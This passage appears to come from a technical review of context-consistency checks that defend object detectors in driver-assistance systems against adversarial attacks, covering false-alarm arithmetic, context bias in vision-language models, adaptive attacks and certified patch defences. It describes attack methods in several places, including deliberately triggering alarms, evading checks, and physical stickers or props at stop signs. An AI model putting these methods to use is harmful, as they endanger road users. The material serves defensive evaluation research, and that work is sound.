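A horse loose on a motorway is rare, but a driver-assistance system urgently needs to detect it. A context check is likely to flag it for the same reason it would flag a car falsely labelled "horse". In *ADC*, Yin and colleagues define context as relationships typical of the training samples. Under that definition, a genuine scene can count as inconsistent simply because the training set contains nothing like it.

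There appears to be no published measurement of how often context checks flag genuine but unusual scenes. The tests of SCEME and SCENE-BERT used ordinary images from VOC and COCO as their clean examples, and a false positive rate averaged over ordinary images is a poor estimate of the rate on rare ones. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows something unusual, and a check flags 90% of those images but only 1% of the rest. Its overall false positive rate would be about 1.1%, which would hide how often it rejects unusual scenes.

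Local training data could help. Yin and colleagues note that SCENE-BERT can learn from a detector's own output on clean images, without human labels. A defender could collect footage on country roads, where cows near stop signs may be fairly common, and the model would learn to accept them. However, an attacker could then use that combination too, and the footage would not cover events that have never happened before.

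### What vision-language models miss and invent

Two tests from 2025 suggest that the scene still strongly influences what vision-language models report, even though these models have learned from far more pictures than a co-occurrence table and so might seem better able to accept a horse on a motorway.

Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, asked models whether particular objects were present in 1,000 COCO photos. Half of the 2,000 questions were about objects that were present but out of place in the scene. To find these, they gave GPT-5 only the names of a photo's larger objects, asked whether a smaller object was likely to be there too, and kept those for which it answered "no". The other half were about absent objects that would have suited the scene, which they chose with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. GPT-5 missed a train in an office in one example and reported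 a nonexistent ball on a baseball field in another.

To measure the effect of this selection, they also asked about randomly chosen objects:

| Model | Real objects missed: random | Real objects missed: unlikely in the scene | Absent objects reported: random | Absent objects reported: likely in the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.5% | 28.1% | 3.9% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.1% | 25.7% | 2.9% | 16.1% |
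| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 4.5% | 8.4% | 14.5% | 47.0% |

Grounding DINO is a detector that searches for any object named in a text prompt. It misses few of the objects that are present, but it reports almost half of the absent objects that would suit the scene. These results depend on the confidence cut-off of 0.25. With a higher cut-off, it would report fewer absent objects but miss more of those present.

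Some of the misses may be due to size, because the unlikely objects were among the smaller ones in each photo. But GPT-5 also missed 16% of the large objects in this test, compared with 6% in POPE, an older benchmark whose objects generally suit their scenes, so context seems to matter even for objects that are easy to see. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better.

After Li, Ling and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 similar questions, the share of absent objects it reported as present fell from 15% to 10%, but the share of real objects it missed fell only from 25% to 24%. For a vehicle, missing a real obstacle may be the more dangerous error.

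In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) tested whether six fairly small models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) could name the object in a marked area of a photo. They used an image generator to replace objects in COCO photos with others that fitted the scene well, moderately or badly. In one photo, a large ham replaces the laptop on an office desk.

Average accuracy was about 80% for the original objects, 50% for replacements that fitted well and 40% for those that fitted moderately or badly. The drop from 80% to 40% overstates the effect of context, since even well-fitting replacements were much harder to name than the originals. This may be because the models saw the original photos during training, and because the replacements are less common kinds of object. The gap of about 10 points between well-fitting and badly fitting replacements is a fairer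 estimate.

Merlo and colleagues also covered parts of the images with random noise. When an object didn't suit its scene, accuracy rose as they added more noise to the surroundings. Moderate noise on the object itself reduced accuracy to about 50% for the originals and almost to zero for the replacements. When noise obscured an object, the models tended to name something that would normally be in that scene.

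This weakness is a problem in a model meant to check a detector, because the model may reject a real horse on a motorway or accept a false object that suits the scene. Neither test used adversarial examples or had the model judge whether a detector's label was plausible, so the error rates don't translate directly into rates of false alarms and missed attacks. The model could be asked to describe the marked area twice, once with the surroundings removed and once with the whole image visible. Comparing the two answers might help show when context is misleading it.

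A more encouraging result comes from Merlo and colleagues, who measured the smallest model's attention to an object, relative to its surroundings, while the model named it. Attention to the object was higher when it didn't fit the scene, even if the model named it wrongly. The same pattern appeared in VISIONS, a set of real photographs of staged scenes, so image-generation artefacts don't fully explain it. A check might be able to use this signal, although a real ham on a desk would produce it just as a false one might.

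### How many alarms would be real

Even a small false positive rate produces many alarms when a check examines many regions in every image. Suppose a check wrongly flags 0.1% of regions, each image has 100 regions, and their errors are independent. The share of clean images with at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{100} \approx 9.5\%$$

A camera that records 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so the system would raise more than 10,000 false alarms an hour. At a rate of 0.2% per region, which Li and colleagues chose for SCEME's example pictures, the system would flag about 18% of images.

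Whether an alarm deserves attention also depends on how common attacks are. If $p$ is the share of images under attack, $r$ the share of attacks caught and $f$ the false positive rate per image, then

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

If $r$ is 54%, SCEME's recall for altered stop signs at a regional rate of 0.1%, and one image in 10,000 is under attack, the check would catch an average of 0.54 attacks and flag about 952 clean images per 10,000 images. Only about one alarm in 1,760 would be a real attack.

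An attack rate of one in 10,000 is high, since it means nearly 11 attacked images per hour of driving. At one in a million, about one alarm in 176,000 would be real. To make half of the alarms real at the one-in-10,000 rate, the defender would have to cut false alarms to about one region in 1.9 million without catching fewer attacks. A threshold that strict would almost certainly lower recall.

Independence is the worst plausible assumption here. Many regions cover the same object and tend to share errors, so false alarms would cluster in fewer images. The table shows how much this could help if the regional rate and the recall stay the same:

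| Errors among the 100 regions | Clean images flagged | False alarms per hour | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.5% | about 10,300 | 1 in 1,760 |
| Equivalent to 20 independent regions | 2.0% | about 2,100 | 1 in 370 |
| Identical in every region | 0.1% | about 108 | 1 in 20 |

The last row is the limit of what overlapping regions can do, and it still leaves nearly two false alarms a minute.

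A system could wait until the check flags several images before it raises an alarm. Suppose it divides the video into blocks of ten images and requires flags on at least five. If errors were independent from one image to the next, only 0.13% of clean blocks would trigger an alarm, or about 14 an hour. The system would catch 72% of attacks that last a whole block, up from 54% on single images. With one block in 10,000 under attack, about one alarm in 19 would be real.

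But consecutive images are only a thirtieth of a second apart and show almost the same scene. If the check gives the same answer on all ten, waiting only combines ten alarms into one, without making that alarm more likely to be real. Waiting should work well against brief errors, such as an object mislabelled in a single image, but it would do little about the horse on the motorway, which remains unusual for as long as it is in view.

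A different kind of evidence would help more than another almost identical image. A motion check, for example, might confirm that the horse's bounding box changes as expected for a horse, and an attacker would have to evade that check as well.

### What a system can do after an alarm

After an alarm, a system could refuse to use the suspicious label, behave more cautiously or ask a person. The best choice depends on what happens if the alarm is false.

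It can be sensible to reject a road sign's label. If a supposed speed-limit sign at a junction triggers an alarm, the vehicle could ignore the new limit and use the one in a stored map, or slow down until it has better evidence. Treating obstacles the same way would be dangerous, because a vehicle that discarded the flagged horse could drive into it. A safer rule would let an alarm change an obstacle's assigned category but never remove the obstacle, since the vehicle has to avoid whatever is there.

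Slowing down is safer than ignoring an object, but it has drawbacks. A vehicle that braked for each of 10,000 false alarms an hour couldn't drive at all, and braking suddenly even 14 times an hour could cause rear-end collisions. A gradual response would reduce that risk. For example, the vehicle might increase its following distance after one alarm and brake only if another sensor also detects a problem.

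People can judge unusual scenes well if they have time. Someone who reviews 50 still images a day would get about five false alarms at a rate of 9.5%, which is manageable. A driver has only seconds to respond and might start ignoring the alarms after the first few dozen. Human review therefore suits stored images much better than moving vehicles.

### Causing alarms on purpose

If an alarm makes a vehicle stop, an attacker may want to trigger one. This should be easier than evading the check, because the attacker doesn't need to make a false label look plausible, and an ordinary attack that ignores context will often be enough. In Li and colleagues' stop-sign test, SCEME raised an alarm on 54% of the altered signs even at the strictest setting. An attacker who wanted to stop the vehicle would count those alarms as successes.

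The attacker might not need to touch the victim object. Saha and colleagues also tried to use a corner patch to give objects a chosen wrong label, and average precision for the false labels rose from 0 to 18.6. That is too unreliable for many purposes, but a single strange label may be enough to trigger an alarm. Leaving a real object where it doesn't belong, such as a model cow beside a stop sign, could be even simpler. The detector would label it correctly, and no defence against adversarial examples would prevent the alarm.

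Repeated false alarms could also make another attack easier. After a week of unexplained stops at the same junction, an operator might raise the alarm threshold or switch off the check there. The attacker could then alter the stop sign with less chance of detection. Recording what caused each alarm and limiting threshold changes to the affected place would reduce this risk. The published tests of SCEME and SCENE-BERT measure how often attackers avoid an alarm but not how easily they can cause one.

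## How to measure what a check costs the attacker

A context check adds a condition that an attack has to meet. This may stop the attacker, or it may only make the optimisation take longer. Finding out which requires a serious attempt to meet that condition and a comparison with an equally serious attack on the unprotected detector.

### The attacker's problem

To attack an image $x$, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that satisfies

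$$D(x+\delta) = t, \qquad S(x+\delta) \le \tau, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $D$ is the label the detector gives the victim object, $t$ the target label, $S$ the highest suspicion score in the image, $\tau$ the alarm threshold and $\epsilon$ the perturbation budget. Without a check, the middle condition disappears, so every attack that works with the check also works without it.

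An attacker needs only one member of that set. If an image has 1.8 million pixel values and the attacker can change each by up to 10 levels, each value has up to 21 possible settings, and the number of possible altered images has more than two million digits. Even a check that rules out nearly all the working attacks may therefore leave many. It protects the image completely only if none remain. Otherwise, its value depends on how hard the remaining attacks are to find.

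A measured joint success rate is a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve, because it counts only the attacks that a particular search finds, which can be far fewer than exist. When Yin and colleagues allowed ADC to change only the victim's region, its joint success rate for hiding attacks on COCO rose. Any attack confined to that region is also allowed when the whole image can be changed, so the restriction can't have raised the best possible rate. The whole-image search must have missed available attacks.

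### What decides how much a check removes

How much harder a context check makes an attack depends largely on whether the attacker can change the rest of the scene. An attacker who controls the whole image can relabel any object that clashes with the target label, but one who controls only the victim object has to find a target label that suits the existing surroundings.

The attacker's effort also depends on whether the check provides usable gradients. SCEME's autoencoders do, because a small change to a feature changes the reconstruction error smoothly. The pair rule doesn't, because its answer jumps from yes to no, but an attacker can look up permitted labels in a co-occurrence table before changing any pixels. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes standard ways to handle other components that make gradients hard to use.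 If a component has no gradient, the attacker runs it normally but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This might work on the step in KEMLP that cuts out part of a sign. If a component is random, the attacker averages the gradients over many random draws, much as Xiao and colleagues did with random crops.

A check is most useful if it still works on the inputs that fool the detector. If the check and the detector use the same features, one change may mislead both. For example, an attacker may hide a pedestrian from both by making the features resemble those of empty road.

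Finally, a check may require several objects to agree, and the attacker may have to change all of them.

### Five changes in one image

Suppose a consistent plan needs five label changes, and each succeeds nine times in ten. If the changes are independent, all five succeed with probability

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

This makes the check look hard for the attacker to pass, but that result depends largely on assuming that the five changes fail independently. If the failures all fall on the same images, the five changes succeed together 90% of the time. If no two failures fall on the same image, they succeed together 50% of the time. Given the individual success rates, the joint rate could be anywhere between 50% and 90%, and 59% is near the bottom of that range.

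Changes made by one optimisation are not independent, because they share the pixels, the perturbation budget and the network's internal features. Some images are also easier to attack than others. Suppose every change succeeds on half of the images, and each has an 80% chance of succeeding on the other half. The average is still 90% per change, but all five now succeed 66% of the time, even if the changes are independent within each image.

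With the usual classification loss, an object that already has its false label with high confidence contributes little to the gradient, so the next optimisation steps concentrate on the objects that don't yet have the label the attacker wants. But changes to neighbouring objects can interfere with each other. Cai and colleagues had less success when an object overlapping the victim, or very close to it, needed a different label from the victim's target label.

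Single-change success rates can't show which effect is stronger. Cai and colleagues list three ways to choose a plan from their success matrix: take the easiest label for each object, maximise the average success rate, or maximise the lowest success rate. They use the first for simplicity. None gives the probability that the whole plan works. Measuring that requires running the full plan.

A white-box attacker can also try again before submitting anything. If each attempt had a 59% chance of success and a new random starting point gave an independent result, at least one of two attempts would succeed 83% of the time. Retrying takes extra computation on the attacker's own machine, and the defender would see only the finished image.

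### Ten broken detection methods

Researchers learned to test defences this way after many defences had failed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten methods, from seven papers, for detecting attacks on image classifiers. It tested each method against white-box attackers, gray-box attackers, and attackers who didn't know about the defence. Six of the ten did much worse than expected even when the attacker didn't know about them, because the original tests had used weak attacks.

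For the white-box attacks, Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change that gave the image the target label and also passed the detection method. In outline, they minimised

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\left(\ell_{\mathrm{label}}(x') + \ell_{\mathrm{detect}}(x')\right)$$

where $x'$ is the altered image, the two losses penalise a wrong label and an alarm, and $c$ sets their weight against the size of the change. This measures the cost of a defence directly, as the extra distortion the attacker needs. The size of the change here is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, not a limit on each pixel.

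| Detection method | Images | Average distortion without it | Average distortion with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" category in the classifier | Handwritten digits | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that examines the image | Handwritten digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Separate network that examines internal features | Small colour photos | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Similarity to training features with the same label | Handwritten digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
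| Agreement between randomised copies of the classifier | Handwritten digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The last two defences forced attackers to make changes large enough for people to start noticing. On colour photos, the randomised copies raised the distortion about fivefold, but the changes were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only defence they had not completely broken.

The method based on training features is the closest to SCEME, since both check whether a region or image has normal features for its reported label. On colour photos, it failed even against ordinary attacks. In 80% of cases, the attacked image's features were more typical of its false label than the original image's were of its true label. Carlini and Wagner beat the method on digits by first finding an image that fooled the classifier and then adjusting it to avoid detection. ADC later used a similar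 approach.

Their first attempt against the randomised copies failed. The defence still caught 60% of the attacks, because the two parts of the objective had such different scales that gradient descent made little progress. They then optimised the image to receive the target label from many fixed copies of the randomised network, and 98% of the attacks succeeded. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the defence would have looked much stronger than it was.

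### Why an adaptive test can still be too weak

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can adapt the attack again. The paper also recommends trying several attacks and counting the best result for each image. If two attacks each succeed on 60% of images but fail on different ones, an attacker who can test both offline succeeds on every image.

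Some defences leave an attacker without useful gradients even though adversarial examples still exist. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), seven of nine defences accepted at a major conference in 2018 relied on this, and adaptive attacks got past all seven.

Defenders then adopted adaptive tests. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But when they attacked thirteen recent defences, almost all with adaptive tests of their own, they substantially reduced the claimed accuracy of every one. Their attacks used well-known tools and were simpler than those in the original papers. Many of the original tests had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and reused it without adapting it to the new one.

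One common fault was a loss that didn't measure what the attacker needed, and ADC has a version of this problem. SCEME raises an alarm if the error of the worst region crosses a threshold, but ADC lowers the *sum* of the errors over all regions. Suppose the threshold is 1 and an image has two regions. ADC's loss is lower for errors of 0.2 and 1.2 (a sum of 1.4), which trigger an alarm, than for errors of 0.8 and 0.8 (a sum of 1.6), which don't. A loss that concentrated on the worst region might get more attacks past SCEME.

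Tramèr and colleagues also found that copying the internal features of a real image from another category was effective. Against SCEME, an attacker could try to reproduce the profile of a real speed-limit sign, whereas ADC only searches for a slightly more normal version of the profile it already has. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no single attack can test every defence, and that testers have to study each defence and tune the attack to it. Running a standard set of attacks is therefore only a preliminary test of a context check.

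This is still true in 2026, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*. Training on adversarial examples does hold up against adaptive attacks, but it reduces accuracy on clean images, scales poorly to large models and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack.

### Detecting attacks is almost as hard as resisting them

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, for image classifiers, the difference in difficulty between detecting an attack and giving the right answer despite it is smaller than it seems.

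The theorem concerns a classifier that can reject an image instead of labelling it. This system is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on a clean image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Given such a system, Tramèr constructs an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$:

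1. Run the original system on the input $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat{x}$. The search in step 2 can't come back empty, because $x$ itself is within range and the system accepts it. The search may find some other image $x'$ instead, but the triangle inequality gives

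$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

so $x'$ is still within the distance at which the original system never accepts an image with a wrong label. Whichever image the search finds, the label is correct.

Nobody could run this classifier, because searching every image in that range is intractable for a neural network. But Tramèr argues that it is still useful for judging whether a detection claim is plausible. The construction needs no extra training data, and researchers don't know how to gain robustness from more computation alone. A claim to detect 90% of attacks at a budget of 8 levels should therefore be about as surprising as a claim to classify 90% correctly at a budget of 4. The best classifiers at the time reached about 79% on the standard collection of small colour photos.

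Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detection methods, and the results for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known. One of the 12 was feature squeezing, which Li and colleagues compared with SCEME. Its published ImageNet results implied an accuracy of at least 67% at a distance where the best robust classifier reached 54%. Most of these methods had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

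### Applying the result to whole scenes

The theorem covers systems that give one label per image, so using it to judge a context check would require extending it. The triangle inequality doesn't depend on the type of output, so the same argument should work for a list of objects if there is a fixed rule for when a list is correct. The rule would have to specify how far off a box may be and whether one missed cup in the background makes the whole scene wrong. Under a strict rule, the detector would be correct on few clean images, and the theorem would apply only to those.

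The check would also have to be robust in Tramèr's sense, which covers every change within the budget. Context checks offer a weaker guarantee, because a false but plausible scene can pass even when the check works as intended. A label check therefore doesn't meet this requirement wherever an attacker can produce such a scene.

SCEME's results for ordinary mis-categorisation attacks on VOC give a rough example of the test. SCEME flagged 10% of clean images and missed about 20% of successful attacks. Tramèr's cautious bound on the total error adds these two rates to the object detector's error rate on clean images. If ordinary attacks had been the worst case, these results would imply an object detector that resists label changes at a budget of 5 on about 70% of images, minus the share it gets wrong without an attack. To judge whether that is plausible, we would need the same figure for the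 best robust object detectors. ADC has since shown that ordinary attacks were far from the worst case.

The result doesn't cover patches because, as Tramèr points out, patch size isn't a distance in the mathematical sense. A small patch in the left corner and another in the right are each a permitted change, but together they don't make one patch of twice the size, so the step that uses the triangle inequality fails.

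### One sticker on one sign

In the physical world, an attacker can often reach only one object. Someone with a sticker can cover part of a stop sign but can't repaint the crossing or relabel the cars. The attacker's problem therefore requires $\delta$ to be zero outside a small region. Within that region the perturbation budget no longer applies, but the sticker has to fool the detector and pass the check in frame after frame as the vehicle approaches.

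This should make a context check harder to pass if the attacker wants a particular target label that the scene rules out. An attacker with more freedom can choose a label that fits the scene, or a junction that suits the label. The invented co-occurrence table shows how easy this can be. At the junction, changing the *car* to "boat" fails the pair rule at $\eta = 5$ because boat clashes with the stop sign. Changing the *stop sign* to "boat" instead removes that clash and passes, since boat has a count of 112 with person and 25 with car. Only a stricter threshold, such as $\eta = 30$, would catch it.

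ADC's region-only test gives little evidence that a check on internal features is harder to satisfy when the attacker can change only one region of the image. On COCO, the region-only attacks that fooled the detector passed the check slightly more often than whole-image attacks did, for all three attack goals. This may be a selection effect, since the attacks that succeed despite the restriction could be the ones on easier images.

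That test changed image files by up to 10 levels per pixel, so it is weak evidence about a printed sticker. The simulated stickers of Li and colleagues look more like a physical attack, and SCEME detected them well, but they were not designed to pass its check. A proper test would optimise a printable pattern on one object against both the detector and the check, then photograph it from a moving vehicle. It should also let the attacker use props, because parking a real car or standing a real sign nearby changes the context without any adversarial pixels.

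### Defences that prove a bound

All the rates so far describe attacks that someone tried. A certified defence instead proves that no attack of a specified kind can succeed on a given input. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) does this for patches that hide objects.

ObjectSeeker draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the image. Each line divides the image into two parts, and the system runs an ordinary object detector on each part with the other masked out. Suppose a sticker covers the left edge of a stop sign. A vertical line just to the right of the sticker produces a part that contains most of the sign and none of the attacker's pixels, so the detector has a good chance of finding the sign there. The system then compares these detections with those from the full image, removes duplicates and keeps the rest. It doesn't require the patch's size, shape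 or position as input.

To certify an object, the defender specifies a kind of patch, such as a square that covers 1% of the image, and checks every possible position. The object is certified if the output includes a box with the correct label that covers enough of the object, wherever the patch is and whatever the patch looks like. *Certified recall* is the share of objects that pass. The proof covers attackers who know the whole system, so it does not depend on how well someone designed the test attack.

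DetectorGuard, the previous method, could certify only about 30% of objects on VOC and 10% on COCO, even for a small patch far from the object. Xiang and colleagues report that ObjectSeeker certifies two to six times as many, an improvement of about 10 to 40 percentage points, and lowers the detector's performance on clean images by only about 1%.

ObjectSeeker's guarantee mainly concerns one patch and doesn't cover faint changes across the whole image. It also doesn't stop the attacker from adding a false detection. If a sticker makes the detector mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, the certified output would still include the stop sign, but it could also include the speed-limit sign. A context check might help to choose between them. Conversely, ObjectSeeker is strongest against attacks that hide objects, which label checks are worst at detecting.

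Additional patches make defence harder. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared nine uncertified defences and two certified ones with one, two and three patches. ObjectSeeker lost less accuracy than most of the others, but the paper reports that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches. Two uncertified defences, PAD and NutNet, kept an average precision above 80% in all three cases, higher than the certified methods. These scores come from one attack, and a stronger one could lower them.

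Later patch certificates include guarantees of a warning as well as of the right label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, which guarantees that the system will detect every harmful patched version of a certified input. HiCert can certify inputs that earlier methods couldn't, such as those the model mislabels even without a patch. *CertMask* (2025) constructs a set of masks that is certain to cover the patch, with computation that grows only linearly, but leaves patches of unknown size and video to future work. *CrossCert* (2024) and *MRCert* (2026) belong to the same line of research.

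A warning guarantee is the closest equivalent to what a context check tries to provide. It would require a proof that every false label the attacker can cause raises the suspicion score above the threshold. If the check accepts any plausible scene, the proof would have to show that the attacker can't produce a plausible false scene, which depends on the detector as much as on the context.

### What a fair test should report

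Without such a proof, the tester has to measure by comparison how much harder a check makes the attack. The tester attacks the detector once without the check and once with it, using the strongest attack available for each case and keeping everything else the same.

| Keep the same | Reason |
|---|---|
| Images, victim objects and attack goal | Hiding is easier than producing a chosen label, and crowded scenes differ from sparse ones |
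| Perturbation budget and area | A larger budget or area can hide the effect of the check |
| Optimisation steps and restarts | Extra steps can look like a benefit of planning for context |
| Queries to the real system | Feedback allows the attacker to correct a failed attempt |
| Knowledge of the detector | Otherwise poor transfer can look like good detection |

The tester should run separate tests for attackers with different levels of knowledge of the check, from none to complete. The tester should also set the false positive rate before choosing the attack. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the share of attacks caught when the method flags 1% of clean inputs, which is a tenth of the rate Yin and colleagues used. For a context check, the clean images should include genuine but unusual scenes, and the false positive rate should be measured per image.

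Let $J_0(\epsilon)$ be the attacker's success rate without the check at budget $\epsilon$, and $J_\tau(\epsilon)$ the joint success rate with it. These are invented results for one check:

| Budget | Without the check, $J_0$ | With the check, $J_\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 35% |
| 10 | 90% | 75% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |

At a budget of 10, the check lowers the success rate by 15 percentage points. Put another way, an attacker who wants to succeed 90% of the time needs a budget of 15 instead of 10, which allows a change 1.5 times as large. If the right-hand column levelled off at 40% as the budget grew, the check would seem to block many attacks at any budget. The tester would then have to try more steps, more restarts and different losses to see whether the limit came from the check or from a weak search.

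The tester can make the same comparison using the number of gradient calculations or queries the attacker needs to reach a given success rate. The tester can also record how much computing time the check adds per image for the defender. A check may not be worth using if it adds an hour to the attacker's work on one sticker but slows down every frame in every vehicle.

The published tests allow only part of this comparison. ADC's test includes an attack on the detector alone, but that attack updates the image one time fewer than ADC does, and results for both are available at only one budget. The zero-query test covers five budgets but has no run without the check. It uses 500 images, so a success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Running both attacks on the same images and counting those on which only one succeeds would make small differences easier to detect.
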